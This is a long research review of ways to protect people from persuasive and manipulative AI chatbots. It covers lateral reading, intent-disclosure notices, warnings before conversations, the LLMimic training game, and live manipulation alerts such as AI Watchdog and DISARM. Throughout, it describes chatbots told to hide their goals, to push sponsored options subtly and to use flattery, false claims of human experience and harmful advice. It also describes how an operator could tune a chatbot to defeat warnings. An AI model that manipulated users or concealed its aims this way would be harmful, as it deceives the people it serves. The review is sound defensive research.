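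Lateral reading also takes longer with a chatbot. Finding out who runs a website helps a reader judge every page on it, but a chatbot can draw each claim from a different source, so each claim may need its own check. Fact-checkers needed 3 minutes 25 seconds for minimumwage.com. At that rate, checking the 37 claims that AI systems made in the contest with expert debaters would take more than two hours, so a user has to pick one or two to check.

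Chatbots also supply their own sources, and a link can reassure people who never open it, much as the reference list reassured the historians. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed a user who said that a link "makes it seem like they actually went in and did research", although the same user had followed chatbot links to websites that didn't exist. In their survey of 1,000 American AI users, reviewing the AI's sources was among the most common ways of checking an answer, but only 14 people said they always checked. People may also overstate how often they check. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, links from the chatbot accounted for only 1% of the non-AI pages that participants visited, though participants also had a search button in front of them.

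Even when a link works and supports the claim, the persuader selected it. Reading the linked page can show that a fact was invented or distorted, but not that one was left out.

A second chatbot would not share the first one's instructions, so it is useful against a hidden aim, but it is less useful against an unintended error. Yazan and colleagues wrote questions that chatbots tended to get wrong because online sources conflicted, and two systems that search the same web can make the same error from the same pages. Their agreement is then weaker evidence than it seems. How often this happens is an open question, and few people currently run into it, since Warren and colleagues found that comparing several chatbots was one of the least common ways to check.

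### Checking one claim

Suppose Nadia decides, before she votes, to check what the chatbot told her. She *stops* and picks the 9% fall in shop takings, because that figure did the most to change her mind. It doesn't seem suspicious, so she would miss it if she checked only claims that sounded wrong.

*Investigating the source* shows her only that she doesn't know who she has been talking to. The information site belongs to a web company she has never heard of, and its pages don't mention the shop owners. She could ask the chatbot who is paying for it, but she couldn't rely on the answer because its instructions are to keep that from her.

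*Finding better coverage* works if she chooses her own words. A search for "shop takings fell 9%" would bring up reports from the first six months, all confirming the chatbot's figure. Asking a second chatbot whether takings fell by 9% would probably get a truthful yes. Instead, she searches for the other town's name and "car-free main street results", and finds a local newspaper article from the second anniversary, which reports the recovery in takings and the fall in injuries.

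The article mentions the survey that the chatbot used, and she *traces* it to the town council's website, where the full results include the shoppers' answers as well as the shopkeepers'.

After ten minutes, Nadia has not caught the chatbot in a false statement, but she has found what it left out. She was lucky that the other town closed its street long enough ago for someone to have reported on the second year. If the closure had been more recent, she might have found nothing.

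The last step of the fact-checkers' procedure, returning to the source, is riskier for Nadia than it was for them. A website is the same when the reader comes back to it. If Nadia brings up the second-year figures with the chatbot, it can reply that the other town had opened a large new car park in the meantime. That might be an important point or one more selected fact, and she would have to leave again to find out which. She would do better to make up her mind about the street before she reopens the conversation.

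## Telling people what the AI is trying to do

Nadia could not learn from lateral reading that shop owners were paying for the chatbot, because no page outside the chat mentioned them, but a notice on the chat itself could disclose it. The notice could be a simple forewarning or an intent disclosure, which also states what the chatbot has been instructed to persuade her of. Both take seconds to read and require no prior training. In recent experiments on political conversations, notices like these cut a chatbot's influence by about half. In a shopping experiment, a warning and labels made little difference.

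### How knowing the aim changes a message

Researchers usually explain the effect of such notices with the persuasion knowledge model, which Marian Friestad and Peter Wright proposed in 1994. According to the model, people learn over the years how advertisers, salespeople and politicians try to influence them, but they use this knowledge only once they recognise that someone is trying to persuade them. A customer may take "this camera sells out every week" as a helpful tip until she learns that the shop assistant earns a commission on it. She may then look for flaws in his claims, think of counterarguments, give the claims less weight or walk away.

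If the model is right, a notice should work only when it contains something people don't already know. For example, a warning that an election poster aims to win votes would change nothing. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, draw the same conclusion from earlier research on sponsored Facebook posts.

If the model is right, a notice could also help against selective facts, where technique training is weakest. Someone who knows the persuader's aim has a reason to wonder what the persuader left out, even when the message is calm and accurate.

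But a notice of the AI's aim provides at most half of an inoculation. It warns people of the threat without refuting the arguments, so they have to find their own counterarguments while the chatbot keeps producing new claims. People also can't judge whether an argument is sound just by knowing the AI's aim, and they may resist sound arguments along with weak ones.

### A warning before a political conversation

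Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested warnings in two studies with 3,208 Americans. Before talking with a chatbot, some participants read that language models can be confident but wrong, can be prompted to persuade or manipulate, and may emphasise one side of an issue. This general warning did not mention the chatbot they were about to use.

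In the first study, 1,992 people discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1. The researchers combined four ratings and a choice between two charities into one score. In the second, 1,216 people discussed one of 15 political questions, such as the minimum wage or the death penalty, with Grok 4.5. One group also read a specific warning that named the question and stated whether the chatbot had instructions to make them agree or disagree.

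The chatbots argued against each person's initial view, or in a random direction if the person started near the middle. Extreme ratings tend to drift towards the middle when people give them a second time, so some of the shift during a conversation is not due to persuasion. Comparing warned with unwarned people avoids this problem, because both groups' ratings drift.

| Warning | Reduction in attitude shift (points) | 95% confidence interval |
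|---|---|---|
| General, housing policy | 1.81 | 0.74 to 2.89 |
| General, 15 political questions | 3.23 | −0.04 to 6.51 |
| Specific, 15 political questions | 3.50 | 0.06 to 6.93 |

Pooling all the results, Orchinik and Rand estimate that the warnings reduced attitude shift by 48.1% (95% confidence interval 36.8% to 59.5%). Slightly more people dropped out of the second study after reading the specific warning (11.6%) than with no warning (7.9%), but leaving out the specific-warning group gave nearly the same estimate (45.9%).

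Telling people which way the AI would try to persuade them added no detectable effect. The second study was too small to rule out a difference of about three points between the two warnings, which is nearly as large as the effect of either. Still, the result makes sense, because anyone who has just read that language models can be prompted to persuade, and then encounters one arguing against their view of the death penalty, can work out the direction for themselves.

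In the first study, the researchers also randomly told GPT-4.1 to use either facts or emotional appeals. A warning that worked only against emotional appeals would be much less useful than one that also worked against facts. Orchinik and Rand found no sign that the warnings' proportional effect varied across the two strategies and the 15 questions. This is weak evidence that warnings work equally well against both strategies, because the test combined the two strategies with 30 much smaller comparisons from the second study.

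### Why a half can look like a quarter

Orchinik and Rand also pooled the results in points. On that scale, the warnings reduced attitude shift by an average of 2.06 points (0.73 to 3.40). People without a warning shifted by an average of 8.42 points, so the reduction looks like about a quarter rather than a half.

The two figures are averages of different things. The researchers calculated the percentage by dividing the effect in each of 32 comparisons by the shift in that comparison's control group, then averaging the results. They calculated the points by averaging the effects directly. Both averages gave more weight to more precise comparisons, but a comparison that is precise in points can be imprecise as a percentage.

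Suppose that on one topic, unwarned people shift by 4 points and warned people by 2. On another, unwarned people shift by 16 points and warned people by 8. The warning halves the shift on both topics, so the average reduction is 50% whatever weight each topic gets. But if the first topic gets 90% of the weight because researchers measured it much more precisely, the average reduction in points is 2.6, which is about a quarter of 10, the simple average of the two unwarned shifts.

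Something similar probably happened here. The first study had more participants and averaged five answers from each, so its confidence interval was about a third as wide as those in the second study. It therefore strongly influenced the average in points, which is close to its result of 1.81. On the percentage scale, comparisons with a large shift in the control group count for more, because dividing by a large number also shrinks the margin of error. The figure of 8.42 is very uncertain (confidence interval 0.50 to 16.34) because people shifted far more on some topics than on others.

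The 48.1% figure could be too high because the second study had only about 27 people per question in each group. With so few people, some control groups must have shifted a lot by chance, which makes the warning look more effective than it was, and those comparisons also get extra weight. The drift towards the middle biases the figure downwards, because no warning would prevent it but it is part of the shift that the researchers divided by. "About half" is a reasonable summary of the proportional effect, as long as nobody applies it to the average of 8.42 points.

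### Labelling the AI or stating its aim

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, which began to apply on 2 August 2026, requires companies that provide chatbots to make sure users know they are dealing with an AI system. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr ran their experiment the week before the rule took effect, to test whether that knowledge protects people from persuasion.

They had 1,500 UK adults each talk with a chatbot based on GPT-5.6 about one of 60 policies. They chose policies on which chatbots had strongly shifted people's views in the experiments by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues. They also used the most effective instructions from those experiments, which tell the model to argue with facts and evidence and to hide its goal.

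A third of participants saw no notice. Another third saw a card with the EU's "AI generated" badge and a sentence saying that they were talking to a chatbot, followed by a banner that stayed on screen throughout. For the rest, the card also gave the position the chatbot would argue for, stated that the chatbot would use facts and expert opinions, and quoted its instructions, including the one to hide its goal. The button to continue appeared only after ten seconds.

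| | No notice | AI label | AI label and stated aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attitude shift (points) | 12.6 | 13.1 | 6.3 |
| Knew they had talked with an AI | 98% | 99% | 99% |
| Openly disagreed during the chat | 7.1% | 7.5% | 15.5% |
| Felt deceived (1–7) | 1.78 | 1.74 | 2.02 |

The AI label made no detectable difference, and the researchers could rule out an effect of more than 3.7 points in either direction. Of the people shown the label, 97.8% remembered it afterwards, but they already knew they were talking to an AI. Almost 30% of those shown no label also remembered seeing one. Labels may still be useful where people can't tell that something is AI-generated, such as a photograph in a news feed, but Article 50's requirement for chatbots does little against persuasion if users already know they are talking to an AI.

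After adjusting for people's initial attitudes, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr estimate that stating the AI's aim reduced the shift by 6.8 points compared with no notice (4.4 to 9.2). A fifth of the people who saw the longer card could not correctly recall its extra information afterwards. If the notice works only on people who take it in, it reduced their shift by about 8.6 points.

People who knew the aim behaved much as the persuasion knowledge model predicts. They were more aware that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, reported more counterarguing and rated it as colder and more manipulative, but they were not clearly angrier. They also wrote slightly more messages, 3.4 on average instead of 3.0. This doesn't prove that counterarguing protected them, because the researchers asked about it after people had rated the policy again, and someone who had not changed their mind might remember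 arguing more.

The card halved the effect even of a chatbot that was arguing with facts. The remaining shift of 6.3 points is about as large as the shift after people read GPT-4o's 200-word text in the earlier experiments.

The researchers can't tell which part of the card worked. Reading that a chatbot has been told to hide its goal might itself put people on their guard. If so, a card might have less effect when a campaign's chatbot is open about its aim, because there would be no such instruction to disclose.

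Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest adding a statement of intent to the label that the AI Act requires. Their model is another EU law, Regulation 2024/900, which requires political adverts to name their sponsor and, if they use personal data for targeting, to explain how. That law does not cover chatbots.

### Warnings about promoted books

The results are less encouraging for shopping. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose from a catalogue of 5,495 well-reviewed books and receive their choice after the experiment. Some used a search engine and others used a chatbot based on one of five leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The chatbot presented five books at a time, one of which the researchers had randomly designated as sponsored.

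| How people shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Noticed any bias |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books listed first | 22.4% | 11.7% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books listed first | 26.8% | 10.7% |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote them | 61.2% | 22.3% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 39.9% |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote them subtly | 40.7% | 14.6% |

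Active persuasion by the chatbot added about 34 percentage points to the effect of listing the books first. Warning people that the chatbot would promote some books, and labeling each of those books, reduced this gain by 5.7 points, or about a sixth. This difference could be due to chance, because the confidence interval runs from a reduction of 15.2 points to an increase of 3.8. The labels may have helped somewhat, but even a reduction of 15.2 points is less than half of what persuasion added.

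This comparison is weaker than the ones in the political experiments because Salvi and colleagues did not randomly assign people to the labelled or unlabelled chatbot. They tested the unlabelled one in January 2026 and the labelled one in February. They recruited both groups in the same way, though, and it is hard to see what could have changed in three weeks to hide a large effect.

Six in ten people who had read the warning and seen the labels still reported no bias in the recommendations. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people noticed which books were sponsored without connecting this to how the chatbot described them. The labels identified the sponsored books, which the chatbot praised, but didn't show that it was also underselling the other four by adding caveats or describing them in a few flat words. These two tactics were the most strongly associated with people choosing a sponsored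 book.

After choosing, people could keep their book or take $1 instead. The researchers then revealed which books had been sponsored and let them decide again. The share keeping their book fell by 5.0 percentage points among those who had seen the labels and by 5.2 points among those who hadn't. Either the people who had seen the labels still learned something new from the explanation, or they disliked hearing that they had taken part in a study of manipulation.

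### Warnings about targeted adverts

Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025), in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, tested a warning about tailoring rather than the persuader's aim. Their three studies, with 1,767 people in total, used real political adverts from Facebook. A language model had estimated how much each advert's style would appeal to people who are open to new experiences. Everyone rated 15 adverts, of which ten matched their personality, and five of those ten came with a pop-up warning. In the later two studies, people read in the pop-up that the advert "appears to be written in a style tailored to appeal to you".

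People rated the matched adverts 0.15 to 0.22 points more persuasive than the others on a five-point scale. The pop-up warning lowered ratings by 0.03 points in the first two studies and 0.06 in the third, and only the third drop was distinguishable from chance. Carrella and colleagues conclude that the warning had no meaningful effect, because a statistical test showed that any effect was smaller than 0.126 points.

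The data don't support so strong a conclusion. In the second study the advantage of matching was only 0.15 points, so a warning could have removed most of it and still passed the test for having no practical effect. The three estimates suggest, with a lot of uncertainty, that the pop-up removed between an eighth and just over a third of the advantage. The warning clearly had little effect on the adverts' overall ratings, but tailoring had added little to them. In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (2024), Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky estimated that matching an advert's style to personality would move about 2,490 more people in every 100,000 over the midpoint of the scale.

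The persuasion knowledge model may explain the weak result. People already know that political adverts are meant to persuade them, so they learned from the pop-up only that the advert's style suited them. Carrella and colleagues point out that some people may have taken this as a recommendation. Participants also rated how persuasive the adverts seemed, but did not report their own opinions before and after seeing them. Perceived persuasiveness can differ from actual change in opinion, as it appeared to in the headset experiment by Wei and colleagues.

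Training people to spot tailored adverts has gone better. Lorenz-Spreen, Geers and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting people's ability to detect microtargeted advertising*, showed British women ten beauty adverts, half designed for extraverts and half for introverts, and asked which were targeted at people like them. Those who had first filled in a short questionnaire about their extraversion and seen their score were right 90% of the time, compared with 64% for a control group. In a second experiment, the questionnaire without the score raised accuracy to 83%, while a description of extraversion alone made no difference. The AUC, which measures how well people told targeted adverts from the others, also improved, so they were not just answering "yes" more often.

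Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues take this as a caution about transparency, because people can't necessarily apply published information about a persuader's methods to themselves. Their experiments measured only whether people could spot the adverts, not whether spotting one made it less persuasive. In other research, recognising a tactic has been only weakly linked to resisting it.

### Why the political notices worked better

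One difference is that people usually come to a political conversation with an opinion. When a chatbot argues against it, they can see at once which way it is pushing, and they can resist by keeping their opinion. Somebody choosing a book has no earlier choice to keep. If they ignore the chatbot's enthusiasm for the sponsored book, they still have to pick something, with only four lukewarm descriptions to go on.

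The wording also differed. The UK card was blunt and quoted the chatbot's instructions, whereas people see "Sponsored" online every day and may have stopped paying attention to it. But forceful wording can't be the whole explanation, because the general warning used by Orchinik and Rand was fairly mild and didn't mention the specific chatbot. Like the UK card, it dealt with how a chatbot might argue, and not only with what the chatbot was promoting.

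People also had little to lose in the shopping experiment. The book was free, the catalogue came from lists of readers' favourites, and the chatbot chose all five books to fit the person's request. Someone could notice the label, understand it and still take the sponsored book because it sounded good. This explanation fits the finding that most people who had kept their book still kept it after learning everything. A notice might matter more to someone choosing a pension or a medical treatment, but these experiments can't show whether it would.

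The results may also differ because the researchers measured them differently. Choosing a book is an action, whereas a slider records a reported opinion, which people can easily hold back from changing. Someone who has just read that a chatbot has instructions to change their opinion may not want to admit that it succeeded, or may guess what the researchers hope to find. The first study by Orchinik and Rand included a donation decision, but it made up only a fifth of the score. Some of the halving could therefore be a change in what people report rather than in what they think.

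The most likely reasons for the weak result in shopping seem to be that people had no earlier preference and little was at stake. Researchers could test this by showing people a card like the UK one before they use a shopping chatbot, and varying how much a bad choice would cost. They could also contact people again later, since none of these experiments measured whether protection lasted beyond the session. The experiments also didn't measure whether people stop reading a notice after seeing it fifty times.

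### When the chatbot knows about the notice

A fixed advert can't respond to a warning label, but a chatbot might. The chatbot in the UK experiment had little opportunity to do so, because the server that ran it was never told which card each person had seen, so it couldn't prepare for the notice. It could still read people's replies and respond to their resistance, and those who knew its aim disagreed with it more often.

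Orchinik and Rand do not report whether GPT-4.1 and Grok 4.5 had any information about the warnings. But in the shopping experiment, the chatbot's instructions said that the sponsored books would carry labels and required it to disclose their status whenever it mentioned them elsewhere. It occasionally presented sponsorship as a sign of quality. Otherwise it used nearly the same tactics as the unlabelled chatbot, and Salvi and colleagues found no sign that changes in its tactics affected how many people chose sponsored books. Adaptation therefore probably doesn't explain why the labels had so little effect.

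But the shopping chatbot had no instructions to overcome the warning, and a real operator could easily write some. Nadia's chatbot might begin by acknowledging that shop owners are paying for it, concede that the street would be more pleasant without cars, and invite her to check the 9% fall in takings. She would find the figure accurate, which might make her trust the rest more. A developer could also train the system on conversations with people who had seen the notice. The halving in the political experiments is best read as the effect of a warning on a persuader that has not prepared for it. The effect on one that has prepared could be smaller.

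### Who writes the notice

In most cases, the operator would write the notice. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr could quote the chatbot's real instructions because they had set it up. The shop owners could describe their chatbot as "helping residents understand how the closure would affect local businesses", which is not false but would do little to put Nadia on her guard. For this reason, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr argue that disclosures should be legally binding and open to audit. Salvi and colleagues suggest independent audits of chatbots' instructions, or rules that keep recommendations entirely separate from commercial aims.

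Users can't find out what a chatbot is trying to do by asking it. In the 1,500 conversations of the UK experiment, the chatbot revealed its assigned strategy once, apparently by mistake. An operator who ignores the rules also loses less persuasive power than one might hope. The subtle version of the shopping chatbot was less persuasive than the open one, but few people noticed the persuasion, and 40.7% still chose a sponsored book, compared with 26.8% when the chatbot only listed those books first.

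Disclosure puts honest operators at a disadvantage. In the UK experiment, people who knew the chatbot's aim found the campaign's methods less acceptable and were more in favour of penalties against it, although the AI label alone had no such effect. This gives campaigns a reason to disclose as little as they can. If some operators comply and others don't, people might also come to assume that a chatbot without a notice is neutral.

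A model can favour one side because of its training data, without anyone having told it to. A notice that the model was given no persuasive aim would then be true, but it wouldn't alert people to the bias. A general warning about one-sided answers covers this case better. Researchers have tried disclosing a chatbot's hidden incentives partway through a conversation, but this also depends on somebody knowing what the incentives are.

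### What notices could do to helpful persuasion

Every chatbot in both political papers was trying to persuade, so the experiments show that notices reduce persuasion, but not that they help people tell a fair argument from a slanted one. A health service's chatbot that encourages vaccination might also lose half its effect if the service disclosed that aim.

Orchinik and Rand believe that their warning was at least partly targeted, because it did not significantly reduce people's trust in generative AI. Trust fell by 0.83 points out of 100, and the confidence interval (from a fall of 2.35 to a rise of 0.69) makes a large drop unlikely. This is reassuring about people's general attitude to AI, but someone who trusts AI as much as before could still dismiss a sound argument in the next conversation.

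Some evidence suggests that suspicion weakens useful conversations. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), accusations of political bias made ChatGPT worse at correcting misconceptions. They also left people less willing to use AI again to challenge their opinions (by 0.20 standard deviations) and slightly less trusting of AI chatbots (by 0.10). An accusation of bias is harsher than the general warning, so the warning may do less damage. Orchinik and Rand note that the warning's effect could also differ when a chatbot is correcting a factual belief, such as a conspiracy theory, instead of arguing about a contested policy.

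This possible drawback is a reason to prefer intent disclosure to a general warning, even though the two did about equally well in the second study by Orchinik and Rand. The general warning is true of every language model, so a law requiring it would put the same notice on the shop owners' chatbot and on one that gave Nadia both sides. An intent disclosure would appear only on the shop owners' chatbot. Researchers could find out how much this matters by testing both notices on a balanced chatbot as well as a slanted one.

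## Training before the conversation and alerts during it

The shop owners would write the notice on their own chatbot, so Nadia can't count on it being candid. In principle, she could do two other things without their cooperation. She could take a tutorial beforehand on how language models come to be persuasive, or she could use a separate program that reads the conversation and alerts her when it detects a manipulative reply. In tests on people talking with live AI systems, both reduced the AI's influence, but the evidence for the tutorial is limited, and the most effective alerts depended on information that no user would normally have.

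### Playing the part of a language model

Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Train Yourself as an LLM*, built a tutorial called LLMimic, in which the learner plays a language model in training. It takes about 15 minutes and has three stages, which match the way developers train most chatbots:

- *Pre-training.* The player predicts the next word of a text. Some examples contain gender stereotypes or manipulative dialogue, which real models also learn from.
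- *Supervised fine-tuning.* The player imitates sample answers, including persuasive messages about losing weight.
- *Reinforcement learning from human feedback.* The player chooses between two acceptable answers, trying to pick the one that a reward model would score higher. The examples include emotional appeals and personalised persuasion.

A score goes up or down after each choice. Unlike technique videos and games, which cover features of a message, LLMimic covers the system that writes it.

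The researchers randomly assigned 274 American adults to LLMimic or to an 11-minute video on the history of AI. Each person then talked with one of three GPT-4o chatbots, which used demographic details to personalise their messages. The first asked for a donation to the charity Save the Children. The second tried to get money by any means, without a charitable cause, in a task OpenAI had designed to measure manipulation. The third helped people book a hotel in New York and promoted certain hotels as "Featured". Participants knew they would not really pay anything.

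| Task | Persuaded after the video | Persuaded after LLMimic |
|---|---|---|
| Charitable donation | 75.9% | 69.2% |
| Malicious request for money | 32.4% | 26.2% |
| Featured hotel | 60.0% | 44.7% |
| All three | 59.4% | 48.2% |

After adjusting for the task and for people's background, Fan and colleagues estimate that LLMimic lowered the odds of being persuaded by 42% (odds ratio 0.58, 95% confidence interval 0.34 to 0.99, p = .045). The odds are the number of people persuaded divided by the number not persuaded. The share of people persuaded fell less, by about a fifth, or 11 percentage points.

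This result is only just significant by the usual threshold. A second analysis of the same data, which also looked for the reasons behind the effect, found a total effect that narrowly missed that threshold (p = .053). None of the three tasks showed a significant effect on its own. Fan and colleagues also excluded 37 people who failed a late attention check, and deciding differently about a few of them could have changed whether the result was significant.

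LLMimic reduced agreement by about as much for the charity (6.7 points) as for the malicious request (6.2 points), which looks more like general resistance than discernment. The amounts pledged are more encouraging. Among people who agreed to pay, those who had played LLMimic pledged more to the charity (an average of $72 rather than $63) and less to the malicious chatbot ($43 rather than $61). If refusals count as zero, the average pledge to the charity rose slightly, from $47 to $50, while the average for the malicious chatbot fell from $20 to $11. But only 11 people in each group agreed to pay the malicious chatbot, and the money was imaginary, so people may have pledged more than they would actually give.

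It is also unclear why LLMimic would work. Players rated their own knowledge of AI more highly, but this gain did not explain their resistance. Trust in AI fell by similar amounts in both groups. Players were not clearly more likely to say they could notice or prevent AI's influence on their decisions.

### A watchdog beside the chat

Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026), in *AI Watchdog*, compared preparation with live alerts in a single experiment. Their 150 American participants planned a week in Paris with a chatbot based on GPT-4o, then used it to research a work presentation on the pros and cons of social media. The two tasks took 28 turns. At ten of these, the researchers instructed the chatbot to use one of five tactics, each of which came up once per task:

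- *Flattery.* The chatbot compliments the user's taste before making a suggestion.
- *Brand bias.* It describes one option warmly and the alternative in a single plain sentence.
- *Claims to human experience.* It says, for instance, that it remembers the smell of the bread.
- *Sneaking.* It brings in a topic the user never raised, as if it followed from their question.
- *Harmful advice.* It suggests, for example, putting clients' names in the presentation.

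The chatbot used the tactics at fixed points but chose its own words and responded to what each person wrote. To check that it had followed the script, two of the researchers read 150 replies without knowing which ones were supposed to be manipulative. Each found a tactic in 88% of the replies that were supposed to contain one and in 2% of the others.

After each scripted reply, participants either chose between two named options or decided whether to accept a suggestion. Compliance was the share of these decisions in which they followed the chatbot. Participants could also flag any message they thought was manipulative.

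The researchers randomly assigned 30 people to each of five groups. One group had no help. Two read a briefing on the five tactics before they began, and one of these also wrote an example of a manipulative message. The other two had no briefing but saw live alerts from an animated dog beside the chat. After every reply, a separate language model, Llama 3.3 70B, compared the exchange with definitions of the five tactics. If it found a match, the dog barked and a message appeared with the name of the suspected tactic and a prompt to think about the exchange. One alert group could dismiss the message, while the other had to write a reply to it before continuing.

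| Group | Compliance | Manipulative messages flagged |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.7% | 3.7% |
| Briefing | 60.0% | 10.0% |
| Briefing and writing an example | 59.3% | 10.7% |
| Dismissable alerts | 53.7% | 4.3% |
| Alerts requiring a written reply | 63.0% | 0.7% |

Only the dismissable alerts reduced compliance significantly compared with no help (p = .004 after correcting for the number of comparisons).

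### Why the briefings have not failed

Compliance was about 12 percentage points lower in both briefing groups than in the group with no help. Each difference narrowly missed significance after the correction (p = .073), but with 30 people per group, that is poor evidence that a briefing does nothing.

A rough calculation from the published averages and standard deviations gives a reduction of 11.7 points for the plain briefing, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2 to 21 before any correction. Combining the two briefing groups gives a reduction of 12 points, with an interval of about 4 to 20. The researchers did not plan this combined comparison, so it isn't conclusive, but it makes a useful effect more likely than none.

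The alerts did not clearly beat the briefings either. Compliance was 6.3 points lower with dismissable alerts than with the plain briefing, but the same rough method gives an interval from 4 points in the briefing's favour to 17 in the alerts' favour. An experiment would need about 175 people per group to reliably detect a 6-point difference.

The timing may have made the briefings look more effective than they are, because people used what they had learned within minutes. The effect of a briefing would probably fade over the following weeks, whereas an alert doesn't depend on memory. The alerts may also have benefited from being new, since people had not had time to tire of them.

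Lower compliance did not necessarily mean better decisions. For eight of the ten tactics, complying meant accepting a suggestion, and a suggestion that follows a compliment may still be a good one. The compliance figures also leave out the decisions participants made after ordinary replies, so they don't show whether the alerts made people turn down honest suggestions too. Poonsiriwong and colleagues also counted unanswered decisions at the end of each task as resistance. There were 54 of these out of 300, and some people may just have been tired.

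The clearest case is a choice between two real hotels in Paris. The chatbot favoured the one with the higher price and lower ratings, and participants could check both hotels on Google. Half of the people with no help chose the hotel the chatbot favoured, compared with 13% of those given alerts they could dismiss. However, this result comes from a single decision by 30 people in each group.

### Making people answer the alert

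Poonsiriwong and colleagues had expected alerts that required a reply to work best. The idea comes from cognitive forcing, which makes people stop and think before they accept a suggestion, as checklists do for doctors and pilots. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes earlier research in which people relied less on wrong AI advice when they had to consider why it might be wrong. The most effective forcing methods were often the ones people found most frustrating.

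Those results mostly come from single decisions. In *AI Watchdog*, people had to write roughly a dozen replies while planning a holiday and researching a presentation. They could type anything, so some may have written a word or two to get rid of the dog. Others may have used the reply to justify what they already wanted to do, or been too busy writing to recheck what the chatbot had said. The researchers did not measure attention or effort, so these are guesses.

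The experiment gives no sign that requiring a reply to alerts helped, though it does not show that it did harm. Compliance was 9.3 points higher than with dismissable alerts, but the difference could be chance (p = .194). There was also no sign that writing an example after the briefing, a form of active inoculation, helped. People who wrote one had almost the same compliance as people who only read the briefing.

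### DISARM

In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) report a much larger effect from an interface called DISARM. They asked 488 Americans to seek advice from a chatbot on a topic such as productivity or whether to trust companies with personal data. The chatbot, based on Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, had a hidden and harmful aim. For example, it might nudge someone who asked about managing money towards high-risk choices.

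After the chatbot's third reply, 238 of these people saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative, followed by a short tutorial. From then on, a tag under each manipulative reply named the kind of pressure it used (emotional, cognitive or social). Clicking on the reply highlighted the manipulative phrase, named the tactic, explained how it might work on the reader and stated the hidden incentive behind it. A summary laid out like a nutrition label counted the tactics and incentives so far. The other 250 used the same chatbot without any of this.

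On a scale from 0 to 100, people without DISARM moved 15.3 points towards the belief the chatbot was promoting, while people with DISARM moved 3.3 points, or 78% less. After adjusting for differences between topics, the gap was 12.1 points (95% confidence interval 7.9 to 16.3).

The gap in points is more reliable than the percentage. People discussed topics they had rated low, so some of the 15.3 points, and perhaps most of the 3.3, could come from the usual drift of low ratings towards the middle rather than from persuasion. The study had no neutral chatbot for measuring that drift.

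### How DISARM knew which tactic the chatbot was using

Before each reply, DISARM's chatbot wrote a plan choosing at most one tactic and one hidden incentive, and the interface displayed what was in the plan. Smith and colleagues based the alerts on the plan instead of detecting manipulation, to find out what alerts could achieve without a detector's mistakes.

The researchers had first tried to identify tactics from the text. Two of them and a language model each labelled 100 replies. They measured agreement with kappa, a statistic that is 0 when two labellers agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa between the two researchers was 0.35 to 0.49, which is only moderate. Between the language model and the researchers, it was 0.01 to 0.11, hardly better than chance.

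The detector in *AI Watchdog* did much better, but its task was easier because the chatbot's instructions called for exactly the features the detector looked for. For instance, to show brand bias, the chatbot had to describe the less favoured option in one plain sentence, and the detector's definition of brand bias mentioned giving one option several sentences and the other only one. The manipulative chatbot in the DISARM experiment chose from 17 tactics and worked them into its advice more subtly.

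The 78% is therefore an estimate of what alerts might achieve if they were nearly always right. The operator of a manipulative chatbot would be very unlikely to share its plans, so a browser extension that Nadia installed would have to rely on the text.

### Naming the tactic or revealing the aim

People with DISARM read a general warning, saw which tactics the chatbot was using and could find out its hidden incentives. The summary of every incentive found appeared again in full at the end of the conversation, before people re-rated their belief.

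Smith and colleagues did not test these parts separately, so nobody can say how much the tactic labels contributed. Intent disclosure alone might account for most of the 12 points. If it halved the effect here, as it did in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, it would account for nearly 8 of them. A general warning like the one Orchinik and Rand tested might have had as large an effect. These comparisons are rough because the studies used different topics and chatbots.

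Some of the 12 points may also be due to the chatbot's instructions, which were to back off when a person resisted. If DISARM made people push back more, the chatbot would have manipulated them less in response. A persuader designed to win would try a different approach instead of backing off.

An experiment could separate these explanations by showing some people only the tactics, some only the hidden aim and some only the general warning, with a chatbot that doesn't give up when challenged. It should also include a chatbot with no hidden aim, because otherwise DISARM might seem to protect people when it has only made them distrust advice. The results contain a hint of this. People rated how far AI assistants in general have their users' best interests in mind, on a seven-point scale, before the study and again after learning the truth about the chatbot. The rating fell from 4.61 to 4.18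 among people who had used DISARM, but only from 4.60 to 4.54 among the others.

### The gap between noticing and resisting

In *AI Watchdog*, people with dismissable alerts followed the chatbot less often than people with no help, but flagged barely more manipulation. Four out of five participants in the whole experiment never flagged a manipulative message.

Flagging is a poor measure of noticing here, because someone who has just seen a dog bark at a message has little reason to flag it as well. But people with dismissable alerts, who had seen about a dozen of them, also rated the amount of manipulation no higher afterwards than people with no help did (3.1 versus 3.5 on a seven-point scale). They may not have believed the alerts. They may also have been unsure what the question meant, because it asked about "dark patterns" and only the briefings had explained the term in advance. Or they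 may have hesitated over a suggestion after an alert without forming any view of the chatbot. With 30 people per group, the researchers could also have missed a modest increase.

The opposite gap appears in the shopping experiment by Salvi and colleagues. The warning and "Sponsored" labels roughly doubled people's accuracy at identifying the promoted books, from 17.9% to 35.1%, but did not clearly stop people from choosing them. Individuals who are better at spotting manipulation don't seem to be better at resisting it either. In *AI Watchdog*, people who scored higher on a test of spotting misinformation flagged slightly more manipulation (a correlation of 0.19) but were no less likely to follow the chatbot. People flagged the chatbot's claims to have human experience more than any other tactic, yet went along with its suggestion 73% of the time.

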